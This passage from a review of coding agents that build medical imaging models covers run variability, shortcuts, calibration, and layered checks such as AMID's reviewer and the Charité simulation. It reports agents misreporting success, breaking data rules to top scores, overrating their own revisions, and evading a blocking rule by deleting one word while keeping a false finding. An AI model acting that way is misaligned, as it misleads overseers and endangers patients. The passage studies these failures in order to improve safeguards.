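| R&D-Agent | GPT-5 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| R&D-Agent | GPT-5.5 | 0.52 | 0.08 |
| AMID in Codex | GPT-5.5 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| AMID in Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| Prepared framework and a researcher's review | Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.69 (official test) | not run |
| Best human entry | none | 0.78 (official test) | 0.40 (official test) |

On tissue slides, a newer language model in the same scaffolding raised the score from 0.00 to 0.52, and AMID's scaffolding added only 0.04. On teeth, the newer model made no difference, and the whole gain came from AMID's scaffolding. Moris and Orlando's workflow used the older Claude Sonnet 4 and still got the best agent score on tissue, which suggests that a prepared training framework and a person checking each stage can make up for a weaker model. This is less certain because the test images were different.

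AMID had a smaller GPU than the agents in ReX-MLE and the same 24 hours, so neither better hardware nor more time explains its gain. However, it ran several agents at once, and Liu and colleagues name cost as its main limitation. They have not yet tested AMID with individual parts removed, so nobody knows which parts of the scaffolding matter.

The newest agents came close to nnU-Net in 2D with less equipment than any earlier system had, which is real progress. But most figures in the table come from a single run, and a second could have given a different result.

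### Running the same agent again

Training a neural network involves chance. A random number called the seed determines the network's starting parameters and the order of the training images, so two runs of the same code with different seeds give slightly different models. Agents add another source of chance, because an agent that starts again will write different code.

The most thorough measurement of run-to-run variation comes from outside medicine. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) asked agents to improve a program that predicts late flights. They ran six combinations of agent and language model 52 times each, under identical conditions. Retraining the same finished program changed its AUC by about 0.0002. Rerunning the agent changed it far more, with a typical standard deviation of 0.0107, which is larger than the 0.0095 gap between the best and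 worst combinations' averages. When two combinations were compared using three runs each, the weaker one came out ahead 28 to 44 percent of the time.

The flight program used decision trees, which train with little randomness. A neural network would add more variation from the seed.

Imaging studies rarely repeat runs. In ReX-MLE, each agent attempted each challenge once. Moris and Orlando used one seed and give no confidence intervals, so another seed might have placed them fourth or ninth instead of sixth. Camyla's two runs matched on whether it beat the baseline for 23 of 31 datasets, but they used different language models, which may explain some of the mismatches. *MedOpenClaw and MedFlowBench* (2026), which tested agents in medical imaging software, reports unstable results when agents repeated the same segmentation cases.

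Because results vary between runs, a hospital that needs one good model can run the agent several times and keep the best result. In the flight study, choosing the best of three programs that followed the data rules, based on their scores on the evaluation data, raised AUC on hidden flights by 0.008. However, ten of the 312 runs broke the rules, for example by training on the evaluation data, and those ten included the seven highest scores. Someone who picks the top score before checking the code is therefore likely to pick a program that broke the rules. On flights from the following year, the programs kept only a third of their improvement.

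The best of several runs is a poor estimate of how a single run will perform. Cao and colleagues' score of 0.602 for 2D tasks uses the best program from about three runs per task, while the median run scored 0.574. This 0.028 difference is nine times the gap between the best programs and nnU-Net. A hospital that runs an agent once should expect a score closer to the median.

Small gains can also come from the choice of test images. Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025), in *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*, examined 347 papers from a leading conference, nearly all written before coding agents were in use. In the segmentation papers, the typical improvement over the next best method was 0.01 Dice, and the typical test set had 62 images. Suppose the difference between two models' Dice scores has a standard deviation of 0.1 from one image to the next. The standard error of the average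 difference is then

0.1 / √62 = 0.013,

which is more than the improvement itself. Christodoulou and colleagues estimate that 53 percent of the segmentation papers had more than a 5 percent chance that their claimed winner was no better than the runner-up. To support a gain of 0.01 Dice, a test set would need to be about ten times the usual size.

Agents make many such comparisons in a day. With a small validation set, some of the changes the Aachen prototype keeps will have scored better only by chance, so the validation score will rise faster than the model improves.

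### Shortcuts

A model can score well for the wrong reason even if the training and test data are properly separated and repeated runs give consistent results. In shortcut learning, a model relies on a feature that correlates with the diagnosis in the training data but has no medical connection to it. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) lists scanner artefacts, imaging protocols, uneven patient groups and hospital routines as sources of these shortcuts.

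Suppose two hospitals each contribute kidney tumour scans from 500 patients. The tumours are malignant in 400 patients at the first hospital, a cancer centre, and in 100 at the second, a general hospital. The first hospital's scanner leaves a faint mark in the corner of each image. Using only the mark, a model that calls every marked scan malignant and every other scan benign is right for 400 of the 500 patients at each hospital, or 80 percent. The model would be useless at a third hospital, but a patient-level split doesn't reveal this because the test patients went through the same scanners as the training patients.

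If an agent cropped out the mark, the model's validation score would probably fall at first, so the agent would restore the corner. Calculating the score separately for each hospital is a quick check. In this example, the model can't distinguish malignant from benign tumours within either hospital, so its AUC would be 0.5 at both.

Real shortcuts are often mundane. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) cites models that relied on the hospital where an X-ray was taken, the maker of an MRI scanner, surgeons' pen marks on skin, or the letters that mark left and right on X-rays. A person can look for pen marks, but the paper also cites earlier work in which Alzheimer's classifiers used traces of sex and race in brain MRI that people can't see.

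The chest drains in the Aachen study are the clearest example in an agent-built model. The corrected model did better on images without drains at every hospital tested. Its heatmaps also located the pneumothorax better than those of medical foundation models (large networks pretrained on many medical images) in all five external datasets. It still found only 55 percent of cases among patients who had a drain, and the agent's user guide warns against using the model for these patients.

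### Hard cases and misleading probabilities

Average scores also don't show how errors are distributed across masks. In Cao and colleagues' task on brain tumours before surgery, the agents' best program had a mean Dice of 0.68, compared with 0.86 for nnU-Net. The failure rates are more useful to a doctor. Of the agents' masks, 18.5 percent had a Dice below 0.5, compared with 7.3 percent of nnU-Net's. Even in runs with a mean Dice of 0.7 or more, 8.1 percent of the masks accounted for most of the room for improvement. A radiologist who looked at ten random masks from such a run would have about a 43 percent chance of seeing none of that 8.1 percent.

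On the 2D tasks, the hardest tenth of the agents' masks had an average Dice of 0.26, compared with 0.27 for nnU-Net's. The agents were about as reliable as this specialist tool on hard cases, but these masks from either would need correction before use.

A classifier's hidden weakness is often poor calibration, meaning that its predicted risks don't match the actual risks. If a model gives 100 patients a 30 percent risk of cancer, about 30 of them should have it. AUC can't detect poor calibration because it depends only on how the model ranks patients by risk. Suppose 10 percent of patients have cancer, and the agent counts each cancer case nine times during training to balance the classes. A patient with a true risk of 10 percent has odds of 1 to 9. The extra weight multiplies these odds by nine, so the model reports a risk of 50 percent. The ranking and AUC barely change, but a doctor who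 orders a biopsy when the risk is above 20 percent would now order one for a patient of average risk.

*Auto-MD-bench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) found this mistake in agents that built models from tables of clinical data. On 15 tasks, Codex scored better on average than simple baseline models, but its calibration error (the average gap between predicted and observed risk) was 0.086, compared with 0.027 for the baselines. Most of the excess error across the four agents tested came from a cruder mistake, in which the agent averaged patients' ranks and submitted the results as probabilities. A patient in the middle of the ranking would then get a risk of about 50 percent even for a rare disease.

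Both mistakes are easy to fix. In runs that reweighted the classes, the average calibration error was 0.160 when the agent left the probabilities uncorrected and 0.008 when it corrected them afterwards. When Zhou and colleagues added calibration to the stated goal of a diabetes task, the average error fell from 0.172 to 0.016 with almost no change in AUC. The agents could evidently produce usable probabilities, but often did so only when the goal included calibration.

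## Why agents miss their own errors

The agents that submitted badly calibrated probabilities corrected them easily once calibration was part of the goal. AUC alone had not revealed the problem. Most silent failures happen for a similar reason, because an agent corrects what its feedback shows to be wrong. This works well for crashes, failed tests and low validation scores, but many errors cause none of these.

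### What the feedback shows

Errors in an imaging pipeline affect the agent's feedback in different ways.

| Effect on the feedback | Example | What would reveal the error |
|---|---|---|
| The program stops | The code looks for a column named "diagnosis", but the column is called "dx" | The error message |
| The validation score falls | Training stops too early | The score |
| The score barely changes | The agent mirrors images and masks together, or loses the voxel spacing | A comparison with the original DICOM files |
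| The score stays the same or rises | The agent puts metastases under "benign" for every hospital | A clinician who reads the mapping table |
| The score rises | The same patients have images in the training and validation sets | A comparison of patient numbers |

An agent can usually fix errors that stop the program or lower the score, but it has no reason to look for errors that do neither. The same mistake, such as omitting the CT intercept, can also have different effects in different programs.

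*Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran, 2026) reports the same imbalance outside imaging. Its agents, based on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, handled orders and staff requests in a fictional company's business software. A wrong field name caused an error message, which the agent could act on. But when the rules required buying only from American vendors, an agent chose vendors with words such as "American" or "Northern" in their names, although the database had a field for the country, and the software accepted the choice. The agents almost always reported success, whether or not they had followed the rules. An agent takes the same kind of shortcut when it chooses a CT series because the description contains "arterial".

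Repeated self-checking doesn't solve the problem. In *Fail Loudly*, another study outside imaging, Yan, Deng and colleagues (2026) examined 580 failed runs of a data analysis agent designed to verify its plans and results as it worked. In 405 of them (70 percent), the agent delivered a wrong answer that looked normal. In one example, an agent had to place two top-five lists side by side. It instead combined every entry in one list with every entry in the other, producing a tidy table of 25 rows instead of five. A table of patients and scans can go wrong in the same way. If a patient has three scans and two rows of diagnoses, a careless merge produces six rows.

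When Yan and colleagues had a program check each operation against the data, silent failures fell from 405 to 289 over the same 1,054 tasks. Faulty merges and conversions fell from 12.4 to 3.7 percent of delivered answers, but errors in choosing which data to include fell only from 17.6 to 15.6 percent. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) gives a clinical example of a data-selection error, in which a group of patients is defined by visit date instead of diagnosis date. Both dates are valid, so a program can't determine which one the researcher needs.

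Agents also sometimes ignore feedback they receive. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026), another study from outside imaging, found that agents still reported a tool's result in 64 percent of the runs where a warning told them it had failed a consistency check.

### Reviewing masks by eye

Once the model is in use, the agent no longer has even a validation score, because a new patient's scan comes without the reference mask needed to calculate a Dice score. The agent might still catch errors by looking at a picture of the mask, since a bad outline is often easy to see.

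Cao and colleagues tested this in the second half of their November 2026 study, using the segmentation programs their agents had built. The agent reviewed its program's masks on 50 test cases per task, in a separate session for each case. It saw the scan next to a copy with the predicted outline drawn on it, or slices from several directions if the scan was three-dimensional. It could rerun the program with different settings or write code to edit the mask. It had up to five rounds, rated the mask from 0 to 100 in each, and chose a version to submit. It never saw the reference mask or a true score.

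Over 91 runs, the review raised the mean Dice of the worst tenth of masks from 0.173 to 0.264 and reduced the share of failed masks from 32.3 to 28.8 percent. The typical boundary error fell by 24 percent. Of 12,336 masks, 1,985 improved and 984 got worse. The agents raised the Dice of 569 failed masks to at least 0.5, but they also turned 185 acceptable masks into failures.

Most of the benefit came from removing areas the program had wrongly included, and progress stalled after the first round. On X-ray images of the heart's arteries, the failure rate fell from 10.3 to 1.0 percent. The figure for the worst tenth somewhat overstates the improvement, because Cao and colleagues selected these masks for their low initial scores, and a mask that starts at 0 can't get worse. The failure rate doesn't have this problem because it covers all masks.

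The agent's review raised the mean Dice over all masks by only 0.027, and it can make good masks worse. In a smaller comparison on heart ultrasound, where none of the program's masks had failed, the review lowered the mean Dice from 0.886 to 0.875.

The agents greatly overrated their own revisions. They changed the mask in 2,107 cases and rated the new version higher in 1,908 (91 percent), but the true Dice score rose in only 1,048 of the 2,107 (50 percent). So at least 860 of the 1,908 higher ratings (45 percent) went to masks that had not improved. In one case, the agent raised its rating from 45 to 65 while the Dice score fell from 0.85 to 0.46.

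The ratings still contained some information. Their rank correlation with true Dice across cases was 0.47 (1 means the same order, 0 no relation), so the agents could tell roughly which cases were hard. When Cao and colleagues compared versions of the same case, the better version had the higher rating 67 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The figure was 70 percent for the Claude agents and 55 percent for the GPT agents. But picking the version with the highest rating gave the same results as the agents' own final choices.

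*Taurus* found a similar limit in CT scans of the aorta. An agent reviewed automatically produced labels and flagged cases it judged to need human review. In one dataset, 17 scans had headers that contradicted the anatomy, and the automated step had put the labels on the spine. The agent flagged all 17. Its verdicts separated failed from acceptable labels well on that dataset and one other, with AUCs of 0.82 and 0.85. On the remaining four datasets, the AUC was between 0.50 (no better than chance) and 0.63. A person who checked only the flagged cases would therefore miss most of the subtle failures.

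### Giving the agent its true score

These results could mean that the agents are bad at repairing masks, or that they repair masks well but can't tell which repairs worked. To find out, Cao and colleagues repeated the review with 14 program-task pairs, using 20 cases for each. In one condition, the agents again worked by eye. In the other, they had the same tools and starting masks but also received the true Dice of each structure after every round, though they still never saw the reference mask.

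| | Review by eye | Review with true Dice | nnU-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean Dice (0.659 before review) | 0.689 | 0.790 | 0.765 |
| Masks with a Dice below 0.5 | 19.0% | 4.1% | 11.9% |
| Failed masks rescued, average over pairs | 30% | 85% | not applicable |

The agents with the true score did better on 246 of the 280 cases and worse on 14. The rescue rates need some care because they give equal weight to each of the 12 pairs that had failed masks, even pairs with only two such masks. Across all 182 failed masks, review by eye rescued 26 (14 percent) and review with the true score rescued 123 (68 percent). Both rates are lower than the equally weighted ones, mainly because one difficult task supplied 88 of the masks, but the gap between them is about as wide.

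A single number can help this much because the agent can use it to tell whether a change improved the mask. In the earlier example, the tumour has 100 voxels and the model's mask has 80, of which 60 lie inside the tumour, for a Dice of 0.67. Suspecting that the mask is too small, the agent adds 20 voxels on one side. The Dice rises to 2 × 75 / (100 + 100) = 0.75 if 15 of them are tumour, but falls to 2 × 63 / (100 + 100) = 0.63 if only three are. Where the tumour's edge is faint, both versions may look equally plausible in a picture, but with the score the agent knows whether to continue on that side or try the other.

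The results support this explanation. Of the 0.101 difference in mean Dice between the two conditions, 0.089 came from making better masks and only 0.012 from choosing better among existing versions. Even picking the best version from every review by eye would have given a mean of only 0.702.

A hospital can't use this method on new patients because they have no reference masks. The comparison with nnU-Net is also uneven, since nnU-Net received no information about the test cases while the agents could receive scores up to five times per case. The experiment is evidence that agents can repair masks when they can measure their progress, but not that they would beat nnU-Net in a clinic.

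### Extra rounds and a self-trained estimator

The agents with the true score also made more revisions, so the extra revisions might have explained their success. Cao and colleagues tested this on four tasks by requiring agents without a score to complete all five rounds on every case. Their mean Dice rose by 0.004 from the second round to the fifth, compared with 0.119 for agents with the true score. Of 34 masks that had failed at the start, the forced rounds rescued 10, ordinary review by eye rescued 9, and review with the true score rescued 32. The number of failed masks grew from 22 to 25 during the four extra rounds.

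An agent can also build its own substitute for the missing score. In seven runs, agents had an hour to train a program that estimates a mask's Dice without a reference. They trained it on labelled cases, using both their segmentation program's masks and masks they had damaged on purpose, then consulted it in every round of the review. Mean Dice was 0.709 with the estimator, 0.700 with review by eye and 0.798 with the true score. Agents rescued 11 of 38 failed masks with the estimator, 10 by eye and 36 with the true score.

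In development, the estimators' rankings of the validation masks had a rank correlation with true Dice of between 0.66 and 0.88. The correlation dropped to 0.25 when they ranked revisions of the same case.

The main reason is that different cases vary much more in quality than revisions of one case do. If the estimator's errors are unrelated to the true Dice, the ordinary correlation between estimated and true scores is

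correlation = s / √(s² + e²),

where s is the standard deviation of the true scores and e is the standard deviation of the estimator's errors. Suppose e is 0.1. Across cases, true Dice might have a standard deviation of 0.2, with some masks near 0.4 and others near 0.9. The correlation is then 0.2 / √(0.04 + 0.01) = 0.89. Among five revisions of one case, the standard deviation might be only 0.02, and the correlation falls to 0.02 / √(0.0004 + 0.01) = 0.20. The estimator is equally accurate in both situations, but the differences it has to detect are ten times smaller in the second.

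An estimator can also rank cases by features unrelated to the outline. Blurred scans and small structures tend to get worse masks, so a program that measured only blur would rank cases fairly well, but it would give every revised mask for the same scan the same score. Training on deliberately damaged masks adds to the problem. Cao and colleagues found that the estimators easily told damaged masks from clean ones but could not distinguish small improvements from small losses in the segmentation program's actual errors.

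*MISeg-Agent* (2026), which describes an agent that helps users correct masks in CT scans, reports that as the masks improved, the remaining errors became smaller and the agent diagnosed them less reliably. An agent that relies on its own judgement may therefore fail to stop at the right point.

Information from outside the image can help an agent find errors. In *SERA* (An, Xu and colleagues, 2026), an agent looked for slices with errors in organ masks, and its F1 score rose from 0.61 to 0.74 when it also had each organ's typical intensities and sizes, measured on reference cases.

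### Silent failures in other software

No published study appears to have followed an imaging agent through months of daily use. The closest evidence comes from a different kind of system. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes an AI personal assistant that runs about 40 scheduled jobs, such as writing news digests and sending them to its owner. Over eight weeks, Wu documented 22 incidents in which something was wrong but every automatic indicator showed normal operation. The system's 4,286 tests and 827 further checks kept passing during most of the incidents. The failures stayed hidden for 13 hours to 60 days, and about 70 percent were discovered because a person reading the assistant's output noticed a problem.

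Wu included only incidents that the automatic checks had missed, which makes the failure of the tests less surprising. The share of incidents that a person found is more informative, but it comes from one system with one owner, who may read the output more carefully than most people would. Wu and an AI assistant also classified the incidents themselves.

The individual incidents show how checks fail. In one, a program looked for a file in the wrong place for five days. Its tests passed throughout because they used the same wrong folder layout. An imaging agent could easily repeat this. If it confuses left and right when writing a converter, it will probably confuse them again when writing the converter's test. In another incident, 67 checks had contained no working code for months and reported a pass every time. Wu found them only after deliberately introducing an error that one of the checks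 should have caught.

The most unusual incident began when a badly encoded character in a text caused a series of error messages, which another program saved as if they were news. The language model that wrote the digest then produced a confident analysis of a nonexistent crisis at Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. The error messages might have alerted someone, but the model had turned them into a normal-looking report.

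Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) studied silent failures in software security in *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*. They ran seven agent systems on 150 programming tasks and obtained 1,030 usable runs. A run counted as a silent failure if its code passed the available functional checks but had a security flaw. Automatic tools flagged 252 candidates, and manual review confirmed 170.

This is 17 percent of the runs, but it's not an estimate of how often such failures happen, because Bai and colleagues chose many of the tasks expecting them to reveal new kinds of failure. All seven systems also used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so newer agents would probably do better.

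In about half of the confirmed cases (82), the agent left out a protection the task required. In 52 it introduced a new flaw, and in 36 it added a protection that was too weak. One task was to fix code that let outsiders run commands on the computer. The agent limited the length of the input and renamed some variables, but kept the dangerous command. The tests used only harmless input, so the code passed.

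Several of the systems had a separate agent to review the work, but in the confirmed cases it rarely noticed the flaw. Often the plan had omitted the security requirement, the programming agent followed the plan, and the reviewer checked whether the code matched it. The same could happen in an imaging pipeline if the plan specifies an 80/20 data split without mentioning patients. A random split of the images would match the plan and pass review, even if images from the same patient ended up in both sets.

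Agents are also too confident when they review work by the same model. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had agents estimate the probability that solutions to 100 programming tasks were correct. With GPT-5.2-Codex, the average estimate was 73 percent and the true success rate was 35 percent. With Claude Opus 4.5 the figures were 61 and 27 percent, and with Gemini 3 Pro they were 77 and 22 percent.

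Asking the agents to look for bugs, instead of asking whether the solution was correct, reduced their overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points. GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates for good and bad solutions by about the same amount, so it became less confident but no better at telling them apart. The other two models lowered their estimates more for bad solutions, though the difference could be due to chance.

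### How undetected errors add up

Even a low error rate at each step can make an error somewhere in the pipeline fairly likely. Suppose step i goes wrong with probability pᵢ, and the agent or a check catches and corrects a share dᵢ of those errors. The chance that at least one undetected error remains at the end is

1 − Π(1 − pᵢ(1 − dᵢ)),

where Π means that the terms for all the steps are multiplied together.

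An imaging pipeline might have six steps: conversion, cleaning, label matching, splitting, training and testing. If each step independently goes wrong 5 percent of the time and nothing catches the errors, the chance that at least one error remains is 1 − 0.95⁶ = 26.5 percent. If checks catch 60 percent of the errors at each step, the remaining error rate per step is 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02, and the chance falls to 1 − 0.98⁶ = 11.4 percent. These rates are illustrative, because nobody seems to have measured them for a whole imaging pipeline.

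The location of the checks also matters. If they caught every error at five of the steps but none in label matching, the chance of an undetected error would still be 5 percent. More tests of the converter or the training code would not reduce it.

The formula assumes that the steps are independent, meaning that an undetected error at one step does not change the chance of one at another. This assumption fails when errors have a common cause. For example, if the hospital's export has removed the patient numbers, the agent may delete a follow-up scan as a duplicate during cleaning and later split one patient's images between the training and test sets. Errors then tend to occur in the same runs. If all six steps always went wrong together, the chance of at least one error would be 5 percent instead of 26.5 percent, but every bad run would contain six errors. If errors never occurred together,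 the chance would be 30 percent. For any other pattern, the chance is between 5 and 30 percent.

A more dangerous mistake is to assume that a check is independent of the error it is meant to catch. If two independent checks each catch 60 percent of errors, together they catch 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 84 percent, and the chance of an undetected error in the six-step pipeline falls to 4.7 percent. But if the same model performs both checks and misinterprets the data the same way both times, the second check may catch nothing new, in which case the chance stays at 11.4 percent. Detection rates measured on planted errors can also be too high, because planted errors are often more obvious than the agent's own.

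Agreement between repeated runs can also be misleading. If each run had an independent 5 percent chance of making a particular error, two runs would both make it only 0.25 percent of the time, so agreement between them would be reassuring. But Mehta (2026) found in *Confident and Wrong* that coding agents' errors often aren't independent. He gave four models 50 real software bugs to fix, with five attempts at each. GPT-5 submitted a fix in every attempt, but only 44 percent passed the project's tests. For 19 of the 50 bugs, all five attempts failed, and the wrong fixes for any one bug were usually similar, apparently because the agent had misread the problem in the same way each time.

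Changing the model or the software around it helps only partly. There were eight bugs that none of Mehta's four models ever fixed. In Bai and colleagues' study, 107 of the 170 silent failures came from tasks where at least three of the seven systems had left or created the same type of flaw. Those systems shared a language model and very similar instructions, as several hospitals might if they all used the same commercial agent. Identical label tables from five runs, or from five such hospitals, are therefore much weaker evidence than five independent opinions.

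## Independent checks on an agent's work

Repeated runs of an agent can make the same mistake, so its work needs an independent check, meaning a test by a different program, model or person. The main automatic checks are applying fixed rules, having a second model review the work, and comparing the work with a hidden reference, which is a set of cases with known answers that the agent can't open. These checks use different information, so they catch different errors.

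| Check | What it examines | An error it can catch | An error it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Files, headers, patient numbers and counts | The same patient in the training and test sets | "Melanoma metastasis" under "benign" in a formally correct table |
| Second model | The code, documents and pictures it receives | A plan that splits images without regard to patients | A misreading that both models share |
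| Hidden reference | The finished model's answers | A model that misses a quarter of cancers | An error that is also in the reference |

Rules and models can each catch errors that the other misses. In *AI CFD Scientist* (2026), a model inspected the output of fluid flow simulations that had finished without an error message. It caught all 12 faults of three kinds, such as missing results and values of the wrong size. But it approved simulations that had stopped before their results settled, because its instructions didn't include that check. *AI CFD Scientist* proposes running a short program before the model's inspection to measure whether the results have settled.

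### Fixed rules for an imaging pipeline

A fixed rule is a short program that always gives the same answer for the same files. Simple ones can catch many errors that would otherwise go unnoticed in an imaging pipeline.

| Step | Rule | Error it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Conversion | Slices are evenly spaced, and the scan covers about the same length as the patient's related series | Missing slices |
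| Conversion | Sampled voxels have the same value at the same position in millimetres as in the DICOM files | Mirrored scans, lost spacing, slices in the wrong order |
| Conversion | In CT, air around the body is near -1000 | A missing or repeated intercept |
| Conversion | Each structure has nearly the same volume in millilitres before and after resampling | Blended mask codes, vanished lesions |
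| Cleaning | Every source file is either in the dataset or on a list of exclusions with a reason | Patients dropped without notice |
| Label matching | Every source label has exactly one permitted target, and the image counts add up | Missing classes, invented targets, lost images |
| Label matching | Class frequencies are similar across hospitals | A mapping mistake at one site |
| Merging tables | The number of scans stays the same | Duplicated rows |
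| Splitting | No patient number or near-identical image is in two sets | Patient overlap |
| Splitting | Every scan predates the treatment that followed the diagnosis | Scans from after surgery |
| Testing | Predictions differ between patients and beat the best constant answer | A model that gives everyone the same answer |
| Testing | The average predicted risk is close to the observed frequency | Ranks submitted as probabilities |

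The pipeline should stop if a patient appears in both the training and test sets, because that is always a mistake. A difference in class frequencies may be genuine, so it should only prompt a person to review it. Before training, AMID collects much of the information needed for these checks, including scan geometry, missing and duplicated cases, label counts and the risk of patient overlap (Liu et al.).

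A rule-based check can approve faulty work when the information it relies on is wrong. For example, a converted scan that matches an incorrect DICOM header will pass. Similarly, the verifier that Bao and colleagues built to find late information accepts an agent's false declaration of where a column came from.

Rules can also contain mistakes. *Veritas* (2026) reports an audit of the official checkers that several benchmarks use to grade agents. In one benchmark, the checkers for 27 of 82 tasks accepted a wrong answer or rejected a correct one. In a programming benchmark, the checkers for 36 of 106 tasks gave full marks to the correct solution with one piece removed. Accepting wrong work was the more common fault. A hospital can test its own rules in the same way, for example by copying one patient from the training set into the test set and checking whether the overlap rule detects the duplicate.

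An agent's work may pass the agent's own checks and still be wrong. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), some agents wrote engineering programs that passed the agents' own checks but failed an independent evaluation. A model can also leave the same case out of both its work and the program that checks it, which *Bounded Loops* (2026) calls an open problem. It is safest for someone else to write the rules for checking the work before the agent starts, and to store them where the agent can't edit them.

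### How AMID's reviewer works

In AMID, several worker agents try different approaches to one task, and none of them can approve its own results. A worker plans an implementation, writes the code, runs it and submits the outcome. The system then freezes a copy of the code and records it as a pending attempt, along with the worker's identity, the approach and the output files. Because the copy is frozen, the worker can't change the code while the reviewer examines it.

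The reviewer works outside the worker's session. It first checks whether the code carries out the plan. This would matter in cases like those Gao and colleagues described, where a coding agent replaced the hard part of a network with a trivial placeholder. The reviewer then checks that the attempt used the right validation split and computed the metric correctly, including whether a higher or lower value is better. The predictions must be complete and not duplicate an earlier submission. Logs or saved models must exist where the task requires them, and every result must be traceable to the code that produced it.

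AMID uses only accepted attempts to choose which approaches to develop further, and keeps the others for diagnosis and repair. Reviewing attempts before ranking them is sensible because the highest scores can come from programs that broke the rules, as they did in the flight delay study. In the second stage, the reviewer also checks that the attempt used only permitted data and that the final model comes from an accepted attempt.

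The CT task on the brain's arteries shows the limits of this design. AMID fell back on one fixed layout for every patient, although the arteries form a ring at the base of the brain that varies from person to person, and some of the connecting branches are tiny. It scored 0.33, no better than the best older agent, while the human reference was 0.73. On the MRI version of the task, AMID used each patient's own vessels, and its accuracy was 0.46 for the front of the ring and 0.17 for the back.

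A model that gives the same answer for every input can meet every formal requirement (the right split, the right metric, complete predictions and traceable code) without being useful. Comparing its score with that of the best constant answer would have exposed the problem, as would counting how many different layouts it predicted.

AMID's results don't show how much the reviewer contributes, because Liu and colleagues have not yet run the system without it. The reviewer probably added little to the gain by making submissions valid, since 57 of the 60 submissions from older agents that worked without it were valid, compared with all 20 of AMID's. It may have helped more by keeping misleading scores out of the ranking.

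### The Charité simulation

*Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) measured what each layer of checking adds, using a simulation from Charité, the university hospital in Berlin. Six agents did three kinds of paperwork in October 2026: recording whether a finding had reached the referring doctor, drafting the radiology part of a cancer case conference, and updating the status of recommended follow-up scans. Because the simulation tested radiology documentation rather than model building, its error rates don't carry over to imaging pipelines.

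The records were synthetic and in German. Of the 48 cases, 43 also had a second version with one misleading statement in an outside document, such as a transfer letter that put a pneumothorax on the wrong side. None of these statements contained instructions to the agent. Six agents worked through all 48 original cases and 43 misleading versions at each of three levels of protection, for a total of 1,638 episodes.

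At the lowest level, the software checked only basics such as access permissions and whether an entry concerned the right patient. The next level added 11 fixed rules that ran before the agent could write to the record. They checked, for example, that a cited document existed in its current version and belonged to the same examination, and that any phone call the agent reported was on file. The highest level added a second model, Gemma-4-31B, which checked each entry against the sources for certainty, negation, timing and contradictions. When a check blocked an entry, the agent received the reason and could revise the entry up to twice.

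An ordinary program scored the episodes by comparing the agents' structured entries with a hidden reference that three radiologists had agreed on. High-severity errors, such as falsely excluding a blood clot in the lung, were those that could have immediate consequences for the patient.

| | Permissions only | With rules | With rules and a model checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes with a high-severity error | 19.4% | 16.7% | 13.2% |
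| Variants without misleading information | 14.9% | 11.5% | 8.3% |
| Variants with misleading information | 25.0% | 21.6% | 17.4% |
| Tasks completed correctly | 60.1% | 63.4% | 64.9% |

The two layers together cut the rate of high-severity errors by about a third, or 6.2 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 3.0 to 9.5), so it is fairly certain that they helped on average across these agents. Adding the model checker to the rules accounted for 3.5 of those points (0.7 to 6.3).

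The evidence for the rules alone is weaker. Their estimated effect was a reduction of 2.8 points, but the interval runs from a 6.1-point reduction to a 0.5-point increase. A second analysis, which compared odds instead of percentages, did find a reduction. Both analyses pool the six agents and were exploratory. The planned analysis took each agent separately, and every interval for high-severity errors included zero, so the data can't show which agents benefit. The 1,638 episodes all come from the same 48 cases, so they contain less information than the same number of independent episodes would.

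The choice of agent mattered more than the safeguards. With permissions only, Claude Sonnet 5.5 made high-severity errors in 7.3 percent of episodes and GLM-5.3 in 27.1 percent. The best agent with permissions only did better than the average agent with both extra checks. Another Claude model helped draft the cases, which may have given Sonnet an advantage.

### Why agents repeated misleading statements

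Most agents opened the misleading document and treated it as reliable, so careless reading mostly doesn't explain their errors. According to the logs, agents opened the document in 83 percent of the episodes that ended in a high-severity error and in 83 percent of those that did not. Of 268 seriously wrong statements in these variants, 156 (58 percent) cited it as their source. MiniMax M3 was the exception, since it often made errors without opening the document.

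In one case, a CT report recommended an MRI of an adrenal mass. According to a family doctor's letter, the patient said another clinic had done the MRI and found nothing unusual, but no report was available. The correct response was to leave the question open and ask for the report. Four of the six agents made a high-severity error with permissions only, and three still did with both layers of checking.

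The rules were unlikely to catch such errors because they check where a statement comes from, and the doctor's letter was a genuine, current document about the right patient. A rule can't detect that a secondhand account of a scan is weaker evidence than the scan's report.

Blocking an entry didn't always lead the agent to correct it. In 41 of the 170 episodes where a check rightly blocked something (24 percent), a high-severity error remained. One agent recorded that a clot in the lung was "definitely absent", based on an older scan, and marked this as a final report. A rule blocked the entry because no final report existed. The agent fixed only the problem named in the message, removing the word "final" and saving the false statement about the clot. Similarly, an agent that matches labels could replace a target that isn't on the permitted list with one that is permitted but wrong.

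A stronger checker did not help when Eminovic and colleagues repeated the test with Claude Sonnet 5.5 instead of Gemma, for the two agents that ran on the hospital's own computers. The rate of high-severity errors was 2.1 points higher, with an interval from 4.3 points lower to 8.4 points higher. They conclude that the remaining errors look well supported by the documents. The wide interval allows for a moderate benefit from a better checker, but their explanation fits the other evidence.

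An imaging agent could rely on an outdated data dictionary that gives the wrong meaning for a diagnosis code. The file belongs to the dataset and looks official, so a second model that reads it will probably make the same mistake. Comparing the code's listed meaning with the patients' medication might reveal the error.

### Mistakes that two models share

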